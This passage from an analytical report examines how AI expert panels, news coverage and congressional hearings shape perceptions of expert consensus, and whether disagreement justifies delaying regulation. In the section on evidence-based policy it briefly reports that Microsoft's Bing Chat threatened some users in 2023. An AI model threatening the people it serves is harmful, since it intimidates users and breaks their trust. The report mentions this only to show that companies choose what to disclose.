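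Independence from governments was more contentious. Developing countries wanted governments to have some way to guide the panel, and richer countries opposed this. The negotiators settled on a vague resolution that left out how the panel should make its rules, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them. Governments had also been unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN's digital office, according to Oweke. The panel's website shows that this office now coordinates the panel, although its staff do not direct the scientific work and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

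Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund paid for the panel's work. Tucker and colleagues note that the report gives no amounts or conditions, but stress that this is not evidence of capture. In September 2026, the British outlet Byline Times published an investigation headlined *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, in which Ahmed (2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a donor does not show that any finding changed, and a single outlet's investigation needs corroboration. But the report would be easier to defend if members' interests were public. The UN Scientific Panel on AI requires members to disclose them but does not promise to publish the disclosures.

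### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* divides the work differently. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the UN, nominated people to an advisory panel that comments on the work. Bengio and the writers control the content. The nominees can object, but the text does not need their unanimous approval.

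That makes it easier to write that experts disagree. On jobs, the 2026 edition reports that economists disagree about how large AI's effects will be. Some expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could substantially reduce employment and wages. On loss of control, it reports that experts' views vary widely, with some considering such scenarios implausible and others thinking them likely enough to deserve attention because the consequences would be so severe.

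Bengio, the chair, has long warned about loss of control, so the passage on it shows that a chair with strong opinions can still report the opposite view. But readers have to trust the chair and the writers to decide which disagreements to include, and a different chair might choose others.

To see what such passages add, suppose that 26 of 40 experts think an event is likely, nine think it is unlikely and five offer no view. Authors could report these views in several ways.

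| What the authors write | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because not everyone agrees | Nothing, not even that the experts discussed it |
| "The event may happen" | That all 40 can accept a weak claim |
| "Some experts think it likely, and others disagree" | That there is a dispute, but not its size |
| "26 think it likely, nine disagree and five gave no view", with reasons | The size of the dispute on the panel and what it turns on |

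The two passages in the Safety Report are of the third kind. They are more informative than a sentence with "may" because they show that experts disagree. But "some" and "others" could describe a split of 39 to 1 as accurately as one of 20 to 20, and if the split is very unequal, the wording creates false balance. The passage on jobs is more useful because it includes the reason for the dispute, whether new work will replace the old, which a legislator could ask a witness about.

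A count of 26 to nine on the UN panel would describe only 40 people, 32 of them from computing, but newspapers would probably report it as the view of the world's experts. A single agreed sentence is also better when the evidence settles the question, because listing a few objectors would make the question look open.

### What each body gives up by departing from the IPCC

The UN panel published its report about four months after its first meeting, while an IPCC assessment takes six or seven years. An AI assessment that took that long would describe systems that nobody used any more. The panel also did not put its report through government approval. Bengio said that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary had advised him and his colleagues to keep science and policy apart.

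In exchange, the panel gave up much of what makes IPCC reports checkable, including published drafts and review comments, the duty to record well-supported dissent, and a fixed vocabulary for confidence. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel might set up a way of consulting outside experts, which suggests it had no formal outside review for the first report. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get even less scrutiny. These protections do not depend on government approval, so the panel could adopt them and keep its independence. Its next annual report is due for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, which leaves time to publish a threshold and hold a round of review.

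The UN panel's report also lacks the commitment that governments make when they approve an IPCC summary. The panel states that its report does not represent the views of the UN or of any government, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, voted against appointing the panel's members. A minister who dislikes a finding can therefore ignore it without contradicting anything their government's officials have accepted.

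Governments are a little more involved in the Safety Report than in the UN panel, because the report has nominated advisers and officials know someone who saw the drafts. This involvement falls well short of approval, and no government has to defend the text. The report's writers have more freedom as a result, but their findings lack the weight that line-by-line approval gives the IPCC's.

The two AI assessments overlap, though policymakers may treat them as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel's report cites the 2026 Safety Report at least seven times and lists it twice in its references. It relies on the Safety Report for several claims, including that AI governance instruments are fragmented and that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", having to act before the evidence is complete. By Clemen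 and Winkler's reasoning, two reports that share a chair, a literature and some conclusions provide less evidence than two independent ones, even if both are right.

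## How news coverage balances experts and what audiences infer

Most people learn about Senate hearings and UN reports from the news. Reporters choose among experts whom a committee or government has already chosen, and often add one who disagrees. Psychologists have tested how false balance in the news affects students and members of the public rather than legislators, mostly using topics on which experts largely agree. But experts are divided on some questions about AI, and a story that quotes one expert on each side of such a question may be accurate.

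### Why reporters pair opposing experts

Quoting both sides began as a safeguard against bias. *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance*, a philosophical paper, traces the norm to British and American newsrooms in the first half of the twentieth century, when journalists wanted to be recognised as neutral professionals and to let citizens reach their own conclusions. Balance also saves time, because a reporter who cannot tell which of two scientists is right can quote both. This makes it harder to accuse the newspaper of taking sides. Broadcasters also favour balance because arguments make livelier programmes than agreement.

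In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" and invited Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, to argue against a man who denied it. Read refused because he thought the format presented a settled question as open. The station found a replacement and broadcast the debate anyway.

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), the best-known count of such coverage, Boykoff and Boykoff sampled articles on global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural variation alone explained it. Another 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% emphasised the doubts. Scientists grew more certain of the human contribution over those years, so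 equal treatment was easier to defend at the beginning than at the end. The count covers only what newspapers printed, so it cannot show what their readers believed.

Some editors have since adopted a different standard. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, quotes 2014 guidance from the BBC's governing body asking journalists to establish where scientific agreement lay and make that clear. The American broadcaster NPR had adopted a similar rule in 2012. Under these rules a reporter may still quote a dissenter but should add a weight-of-evidence statement, a sentence on what most experts think or what most of the evidence supports. This approach assumes that readers will use the statement to judge between the two people quoted.

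### How two comments can blur a full count

Koehler tested that assumption under conditions that should have favoured it. He gave every participant a full count of an expert panel's votes, so nobody had to guess how opinion was divided. Some also read a comment from one expert on each side, and he told them how he had picked the comments.

The first three experiments used film critics. Koehler recruited Americans online, paid them 25 cents each and analysed the answers of 740. Participants saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, and estimated its overall score out of 100 on a review website. Critics had largely agreed that five of the films were good and had divided over the other five. People who also read an excerpt from the most positive and the most negative review distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. The effect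 sizes were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest effect came from the only experiment in which participants had to rate each excerpt, and so had to read it.

The effects were smaller in points. The excerpts shrank the average gap between estimates for praised and controversial films from 35.4 points to 34.3 in the first experiment, and from 35.1 to 30.5 in the third. Participants who had seen the counts still distinguished between the two kinds of film on average.

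The third experiment also included people who read two middling reviews instead of two extreme ones. They rated the critics' general agreement almost one standard deviation higher than people who saw only the counts did, while readers of the extreme reviews rated it about one standard deviation lower. The question's wording may explain part of this difference, because participants could have taken "the reviews" to mean the excerpts they had just read. But the result suggests that presenting two similar opinions can make experts seem to agree more than a full count shows.

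For the fourth experiment, Koehler used real votes by a University of Chicago panel of leading economists. Each of 393 participants saw one of four statements, shortened below. The last two columns give the chances for two economists picked at random from a large profession with the same split.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Both give the same answer | One agrees, one disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
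| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% | 4% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% | 7% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant US wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% | 19% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% | 27% |

If two economists were picked at random, one would support the carbon-tax statement and the other oppose it about once in 27 tries, but a balanced news story always presents one of each. Pairing a supporter with an opponent distorts opinion less on the minimum wage, though it still leaves out the quarter of economists who were undecided.

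Participants who read the two comments perceived less agreement on the first two statements than those who saw only the percentages. The comments made little difference on the two divisive statements. The effect was modest, accounting for 2.8% of the variation in perceived agreement after excluding variation due to the other factors in the experiment. The comments also lowered ratings of whether experts agreed enough for the government to rely on their opinion, again mainly on the two statements with strong agreement.

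The order of the comments did not change how much agreement people perceived, but it did affect their answers to the policy question. The average rating on a five-point scale was 3.25 when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the opponent's did. If congressional hearings work like short written comments, the staff who arrange the order of witnesses may have some influence.

Koehler offers several explanations for the main result:

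- People may fail to allow for how someone chose a comment. In an earlier study, participants who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard generalised to other guards, even though they knew the interviewee was unusual.
- Two opposing comments may lead people to think of a question as having two sides, which draws their estimates towards the middle.
- A visible conflict may make people feel less certain of everything connected with it, including the count.

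He did not test which of these was responsible, and each would need a different remedy. If people think in terms of two sides, quoting several experts in proportion to their numbers should help. If they overlook how the comments were selected, a reporter could explain why the dissenter is in the story.

Earlier experiments gave less consistent results. In one that Koehler describes, a comment from a disagreeing expert had no reliable effect on how certain the science seemed. In another, conflicting articles increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on a second. Koehler's own materials avoided subjects on which people already hold strong opinions. They were also short and dry, and he suspects a filmed debate would have a stronger effect.

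### Statements, warnings and extra guests

Telling audiences where most experts stand may do much to correct the impression that balanced coverage leaves. *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian's arguments, alone or alongside a climate scientist's view, lowered participants' estimates of how far experts agree, whatever the contrarian's expertise. Participants who then read a weight-of-evidence statement showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs and estimates moved closer to the science than before.

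These results seem to conflict with Koehler's, since his participants had an exact count and the comments still affected them. But Koehler had no group that read the comments without the count, so he could not measure how much error the count had prevented. A statement of what experts think may remove most of the error but not all of it, and it may work better as a sentence than as a table of percentages.

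The evidence is less clear on whether a dissenter's credentials matter. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which participants believed a scientific claim slightly less when the person disputing it had expertise in the relevant field (an effect of 0.14 standard deviations). Telling participants that this person had a conflict of interest had no significant effect on belief. Relevant expertise is close to discipline, and conflict of interest is close to sector. If both results hold for AI, readers will give a little extra weight to a dissenting computer scientist and may not discount the opinion of someone whose employer profits from AI. However, the experiment did not measure perceived consensus.

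A message can affect perceived consensus on its own, without a rebuttal or a rival message. PsyPost's *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model* reports an experiment with 755 people in which those who read misinformation about climate change perceived less agreement among scientists than those who did a neutral task. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports that seeing a sceptical claim a second time made it seem truer, in samples where at least 90% of participants accepted climate science. A dissenter who appears in many balanced stories may therefore gain credibility from familiarity alone.

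A broadcaster could try to convey the weight of opinion by inviting, say, five guests from one side and one from the other. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested this on 887 German university students. The students read about an invented disease and its vaccine, then watched a mock television discussion in which a guest attacked the vaccine's safety and the authorities' honesty. Some versions had three defenders of vaccination and three opponents, and others had five defenders and one opponent. The researchers measured the students' attitudes to the vaccine and their intention to have it, before and after the discussion.

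Having defenders outnumber the opponents made no measurable difference, accounting for at most 0.6% of the variation in how attitudes, intentions or confidence changed across all three experiments. Yet at least 80% of the students whom Schmid and colleagues asked could recall how many guests were on each side. A defender's direct reply to the opponent worked much better, accounting for 6 to 12% of the variation in how attitudes changed.

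Schmid and colleagues also showed some students a short explanation of false balance before the debate. This warning reduced the damage to the students' intentions and confidence in both experiments that included it, but it protected their general attitude to the vaccine in only one. Its effects were small, mostly explaining 2 to 4% of the variation. The warning described false balance in general, without specifying whether the coming debate had this fault, so it is easy to reuse. However, it could mislead an audience about to watch a debate on a question that experts do dispute.

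Someone who treated a panel as a sample of the profession would be swayed much more by a five-to-one split than by a three-to-three split. If real audiences respond as weakly to numbers as these students did, overrepresenting one group may mislead them less than one would expect from the seat counts, and adding seats for the majority may do little to correct them. It would matter more whether a view appears at all and whether anyone answers it. But Schmid and colleagues did not ask the students how much they thought experts agreed, so the students might have recognised that most experts supported the vaccine and still found the opponent's story disturbing.

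Perceived consensus is easier to change than opinions about policy. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* reports an experiment in which 10,527 people read a message about scientists' agreement. The message corrected their estimates of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but raised their own belief in human-caused climate change by at most 0.10 and did not directly increase support for public action. Right-leaning people and those with low trust in climate scientists, whose first estimates were further off, corrected their estimates more. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* reports a similar pattern for vaccination. Messages raised perceived consensus by about ten percentage points, but there was no evidence that this increased support.

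*The gateway (mis)belief model* cites a study by Aklin and Urpelainen, who found that support for environmental policies fell when they described scientific agreement as 80% instead of 98%. If that is right, a small, visible minority of dissenting experts could weaken support for a policy more than a correction would restore it.

### Whom reporters quote about AI

The experiments concern films, economics, climate change and vaccines, so applying them to AI is extrapolation. How AI experts appear in the news is better documented, although most researchers have counted the experts by employer.

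In 2018, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, published an early study of AI news coverage, *An Industry-Led Debate*. Brennen, Nielsen and Philip Howard examined eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Of the individual sources, 33% came from industry and 17% were academics.

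A follow-up, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, examined how often news archives up to September 2019 mentioned the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. In each country, ten scholars received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the 300 scholars had none. Scholars with links to industry made up 16% of the group and received 65% of the news mentions, but only 18% of the academic citations.

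These links to technology companies may have brought the professors press attention, since the companies have large publicity departments. But companies also recruit professors who are already famous. Newsroom habits explain some of the concentration of coverage on a few experts. Reporters told the researchers that they return to people who speak well, and one described rewriting quotes that another outlet had gathered. A legislator who sees the same professor quoted in five newspapers may mistake a single interview for five separate endorsements.

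In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) studied *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. Reporters tended to call company staff "experts" and more often presented academics and campaigners as sceptics. The sample covers only one newspaper over three months, and Barakat works for a firm concerned with the politics of technology. Her proportions are close to those of the hypothetical panel of two industry staff and one academic, built from Field's averages, that leaned towards calling catastrophic risks overstated. The comparison is rough because the remaining third of the people quoted includes officials and campaigners, and because the executives reporters like to quote may not share their employees' views.

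In Germany the balance of sectors was more even. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, analysed articles about text-generating AI in ten newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024, and found that scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often. They also sorted sources by the kind of knowledge they offered, which is closer to discipline than to employer. They distinguished people who can explain how the technology works, people who can build it, specialists in its ethics, and politicians and users. Practical knowledge of building AI was more common than either scientific explanation or professional ethical judgement, and independent assessments of how the technology works were scarce. So a newspaper can quote as many scientists as businesspeople and still offer little independent technical judgement, perhaps because many of the scientists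 study something else.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three elite American dailies were generally cautious about AI, but more positive when only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed the effects on society and the economy. Neither result shows how often experts from each discipline were quoted. But if sources still come mainly from technology companies, reporters are asking engineers and executives about subjects that sociologists and economists study.

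Readers may also infer expert alarm from a newspaper's tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American coverage of AI emphasises cautionary lessons more than coverage elsewhere. Much of this difference disappears after allowing for the fact that North American news is generally more negative, including in articles that aren't centred on AI. An American reader could therefore mistake the general negativity of local news for expert concern about AI.

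### When the experts really are divided

The philosophical case against balance in *The Epistemic Dangers of Journalistic Balance* rests on what philosophers call higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the state of the evidence. It runs as follows:

1. A respected broadcaster that gives someone airtime signals that the person is worth hearing.
2. A broadcaster that stages a debate between two such people signals that the evidence has not settled the question.
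3. Most listeners cannot check the science and rely on news organisations to learn where it stands. They may therefore be reasonable to suspend judgement.
4. Editors can foresee this. If the evidence in fact strongly favours one side, they are to blame for the error, even if they did not intend it.

The paper compares two situations. In one, a woman who has inherited a painting asks two art historians whether it is by a famous artist, and they disagree. She has no reason to trust one more than the other, so she sensibly leaves the question open. In the other, a newspaper reports a similar dispute without mentioning that nearly all art historians reject the method one of the experts used. The reader reasons just as the woman did and ends up misinformed.

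The argument applies to AI questions that have settled answers. Presenting a debate about whether people can get past a model's safeguards, for example, would be false balance. The argument does not apply in the same way to whether catastrophic risks are overstated, because Field's respondents were divided. On that question, readers are in the same position as the woman with the painting, and a story that quoted one expert on each side would have given them a fair idea of the answers.

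The first three steps also work in reverse. A broadcaster that interviews only experts who fear catastrophe, or only those who dismiss it, gives listeners the impression that the question is settled, and they are no better able to check that impression than an impression of disagreement. Editors who report agreement on an open question are as much to blame as those who stage a debate on a settled one. Reporting that experts agree on whether the risks are overstated would create a false consensus. Field found much more agreement on whether technical researchers should be concerned about those risks, so interviewing two opposed experts on that question would understate the agreement.

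Reporters have to check the balance of expert opinion on each question separately, and for AI they have poor data to check against. Climate reporters can cite repeated surveys of specialists, but the surveys on AI catastrophe have low response rates. Reporters would be more useful if they gave the question, the group surveyed and the percentage, for example that 43% of a small sample, mostly academic AI researchers, called the risks overstated. Writing "most experts" without those details may mislead audiences as much as a staged debate would.

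Forecasts require a different kind of pairing, because experts' estimates fall along a range. A reporter covering LEAP's forecasts, for example, could quote one expert from near each end of the middle half and state that half the panel fell between them. Quoting the experts with the highest and lowest forecasts would make a more striking story, but almost no one on the panel would share their views.

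The strongest reason to keep dissenters in the news is that majorities can be wrong. In 2024, most machine-learning researchers expected much slower progress in mathematics than AI went on to make. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay against false balance, quotes the science writer Boyce Rensberger as wanting weight apportioned "according to the balance of evidence". A weight-of-evidence statement based on the 2024 forecasts would have described expert opinion correctly but misled readers about the future. Journalists can reduce this risk by reporting what experts think at a given date, and why, rather than presenting the majority view as the answer.

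Readers can also draw the wrong practical conclusion from an accurate story. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022), Rapp describes people who hear two sides and prefer the more comforting one, reasoning that they need not worry if somebody thinks there is no reason to. Someone who hears two AI experts disagree about catastrophe may be right to leave the question open, but that does not mean governments should wait.

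## What legislators take from the experts they hear

Unlike newspaper readers, legislators can get advice from staff, colleagues and private briefings, so a panel of witnesses may do little to shape how much they think experts agree. Researchers have studied whether legislators respond to emails about AI, how members of Congress question scientists, and how officials revise their opinions when they see evidence. None of these studies included the direct test of asking legislators, before and after a hearing, what share of AI experts hold a view.

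### Advisers and colleagues

Some experts work inside legislatures. Wagstaff (2026), a computer scientist who spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 through a fellowship that places scientists in government. A senator with such an adviser can ask whether a witness's opinion is common or unusual in the field. A project description by Rutgers (2024) suggests that people inside government may have more influence than think tanks, expert panels or journalists, because they see policymakers routinely. But in-house advice, like a panel's, can be unrepresentative of the field, because a single adviser draws on only one person's training.

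Legislators also learn about bills from one another. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare positions on bills with and without a briefing. Legislators also took cues from colleagues who knew more about a bill. A witness may therefore influence members who never attended the hearing, and those members may not know where their colleague's opinion came from.

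### What British MPs know about climate findings

Expert agreement can fail to reach legislators even on climate change, where the IPCC writes for them and governments approve its summaries. Kenny and Geese (2025), in *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, tested 100 British MPs on one heavily publicised finding. In late 2023 they asked by what year global emissions had to peak to keep warming to 1.5 °C, and offered six dates from 2025 to 2050. Only 15% of the MPs chose the right one, 2025, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing. The public did about as well, at 14%.

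The MPs' answers differed by party. About 27% of Labour MPs were right, compared with 9% of Conservatives.

A single date is a narrow test, because an MP might know that scientists want rapid cuts without remembering the year, and those who answered 2050 may have been thinking of Britain's net zero target. MPs did better on a broader question. Johnstone's *Confusion among MPs over net zero* reports that in a YouGov poll of 108 MPs in April 2025, 66% recognised that reaching net zero is essential to stopping climate change and 10% said the opposite. Neither survey included a question about how many scientists agree, so an MP who answered wrongly could still have believed that scientists were united about something else.

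American officials also combine knowledge with partisanship. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) surveyed officials and the public in parallel on factual questions. The officials were consistently better informed, but Democratic and Republican officials disagreed about the facts as much as their parties' voters did.

### An email experiment with state legislators

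The largest experiment on legislators and AI measured their attention. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to send each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails, assigned at random. Some emails contained expert information, with a link to a fact sheet. Others told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also framed AI as an issue of either economic and technological competition or ethics. All invited the legislator to a webinar that December.

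The Schiffs measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, webinar registrations and attendance. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 5% of the control group had engaged, the rates would have been 6.4% for expert information and 6.7% for stories. The ethical and economic frames did equally well.

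*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the stories as at least as "persuasive" as expert information. That is too strong, because the experiment measured clicks, which show interest and not a change of mind. Some of the clicks may also have come from staff. The expert information was a set of facts from one organisation, with no indication of how many experts accepted them, so the experiment cannot show what legislators infer about consensus.

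Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states with less experience of AI policy. The Schiffs see the first result as a dilemma because the legislatures with the fewest resources arguably need the information most.

The ethical frame worked regardless of party in 2021, but that may no longer be true. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) describes American AI policymaking as bipartisan at first and later contested.

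### How members of Congress question scientists

A member who uses a hearing to learn should ask different questions from one who uses it to perform. In *Scientists in Congress*, Ban, Park and You examined this using transcripts of committee hearings from 1997 to 2018. They identified witnesses from universities and think tanks, and scored members' questioning for analytical engagement and for grandstanding, when members use their time to make political statements.

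Members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned research witnesses, especially when the witnesses came from think tanks or the hearing was on a polarised issue. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less analytically, most of all with university scholars. Members whose constituents had less education grandstanded more towards researchers.

A member who grandstands seems to be focused on voters and may leave the hearing with the same idea of expert opinion, but could still listen to the answers or read the written testimony later. The categories group witnesses by employer, so the results do not show whether members treat an economist differently from a computer scientist. The transcripts also end before the AI hearings of 2023, when AI was a less partisan subject than many that Congress had debated in the previous two decades.

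### How officials revise their opinions

Officials do change their minds in surveys. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) presented established expert findings on three policy debates to American state and local policymakers. The findings suited Republicans in some debates and Democrats in others, and officials moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues replicated the study almost perfectly in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*

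Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Each official saw evidence on two of four policies, which included rent control and stand-your-ground laws. The evidence was either strong, from several large studies, or weak, from a single small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it. Together with the email experiment, this suggests that a story can get legislators' attention but that evidence does more to change their opinions. The researchers warn that partisan pressure may be stronger on high-profile national issues.

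Officials are not as good at judging small differences in reliability. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and headquarters. About a fifth were policymakers (government programme officers and mid-level staff), and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment, saw results from two further studies, and then repeated the exercise. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied how precise the results were and whether they were better or worse than the participant had expected.

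They compared the answers with Bayes' rule, which in this case gives:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

*k* = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 percentage points and sees a study that found 4. If the study's variance equals that of the official's estimate, *k* is one half and the new estimate should be 3. If the study's variance is four times as large, *k* is one fifth and the estimate should rise only to 2.4. Participants adjusted less for a study's precision than the rule requires. They also changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule implies, with an uncertainty interval 31% narrower.

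The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference in bias between the groups, which suggests that they disagreed because they had seen different evidence.

If legislators treat expert opinion as these participants treated studies, they may give three witnesses nearly as much weight as a survey of a thousand experts. Nobody has tested this, and the participants were judging a programme's effect rather than opinions about AI. Participants took better account of precision when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, so it may help if witnesses who claim that most experts agree also say how many experts answered the question.

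### From "one day" to "productive uses"

In her study of hearing transcripts, Leach argues that senators often leave out witnesses' qualifications and speak as though the claims were proven. She compares the first two "Oversight of AI" hearings. At the first, Sam Altman said OpenAI was working on tools that could "one day" help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer, but added that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, said that there were "enormously productive uses" of AI, including curing cancer, screening X-rays and developing technology that could help to stop climate change.

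Blumenthal repeated both of Altman's examples but left out the warning that AI could not yet do either. He also listed cancer cures, which were still a hope, alongside X-ray screening, which was already in use. He kept some of the uncertainty about climate change, speaking of technology that "can help" and still had to be developed.

The sequence shows uptake, meaning that Blumenthal made the claim himself after Altman did, but it cannot show that Altman caused him to believe it. Nobody recorded what Blumenthal thought before the first hearing, and cancer and climate change are common examples of what AI might do. At that same hearing, Senator Dick Durbin said he had "heard of" AI's enormous potential and mentioned drug companies using it to find new treatments, so senators were probably hearing such claims elsewhere. Leach also chose examples she considered representative and did not count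 how often senators kept a witness's caveat. The claim was about what AI can do, so Blumenthal's repeating it doesn't show how many experts he thought agreed with it.

### Persuasion or choice of witness

When legislators and their witnesses agree after a hearing, the witnesses may have persuaded the chair, or the chair may have invited people who already shared the chair's view. The hearing record looks the same in both cases. Mclaren, in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, summarises the research on witness lists as showing that policymaking depends heavily on partisan strategy and on signals to voters and interest groups, which supports the second explanation. Josh Hawley's hearing on rogue AI also fits that explanation, since he used it to call for regulation he already favoured.

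Researchers could test whether hearings change legislators' views, or whether chairs choose witnesses who already agree with them, by studying members who did not choose the witnesses. They could ask all committee members, and similar legislators outside the committee, what share of AI researchers think catastrophic risks are overstated, once before the witness list exists and again after the hearing. If minority-party members moved towards the panel's view and the outside legislators did not, the panel would be the likely cause. If only the chair's allies agreed with the panel, and had done so before the hearing, the choice of witnesses would be the better explanation.

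A randomised version would be stronger. Panels could be assigned by lottery, as Zelizer assigned briefings, so that some legislators heard two industry researchers and one safety researcher and others heard the reverse. Each group would then estimate opinion in the whole field. If legislators allowed for how their panel was chosen, the two groups would give the same estimate.

Both accounts can also be true of a single hearing. The chair may choose witnesses to support a settled view, and the other members, who have none, may take the panel as a fair sample. The experiments by Lee and by the Good Authority researchers make this plausible, because the officials in them responded to evidence someone else had selected.

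### Whether disagreement is a reason to wait

A legislator who concludes that experts disagree still has to decide what to do. Many people have argued that governments should hold back until the evidence is better. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) opposes this view and quotes a range of its supporters. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, and said policy must rest on empirical evidence. Representative Zoe Lofgren and others had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that such models would cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to act only once they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that estimates of the probability of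 disaster from AGI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against.

There is a good case for waiting. A rule written before anyone understands a danger may target the wrong one, burden researchers and small companies, and be hard to repeal. Disagreement among experts may also mean that nobody yet knows enough to write a sensible rule. The poor record of AI forecasts gives some support to waiting, but most of those forecasts underestimated progress, which is a reason to act sooner.

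Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so a legislator who waits for it will neglect some risks:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report explaining why.
- Researchers study what is easy to measure, and a laboratory test is easier to run than a study of AI's effects on society.
- A new kind of disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.
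- The technology industry pays for much of the research. Most computer science professors in one study had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them.

They also point to history. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies emphasised scientific doubt to delay regulation long after it was needed.

The analogy with tobacco has limits. Calling for more research is a delaying tactic when the evidence is already strong, as it was for smoking, but it can be sincere when the question is still open. On catastrophic risk from AI, surveys such as Field's found real disagreement among people with no obvious reason to invent it. A legislator who hears a call for more research therefore has to know whether the question is settled.

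More usefully, Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. They accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. Of the 15 process measures they list, they count nine that the EU had fully adopted by February 2025. The United States and Britain had each fully adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

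They expect two objections. The first is that developers may find the rules burdensome, but the leading companies have already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. The second is that the information may lead to stricter rules later, but they argue that this would happen because the evidence had persuaded policymakers, as it should. They call the cost of registering a model by mistake "practically negligible". That is probably true for a large company filling in a form, but less obviously true for 15 measures together, or for a small developer accidentally covered by a threshold.

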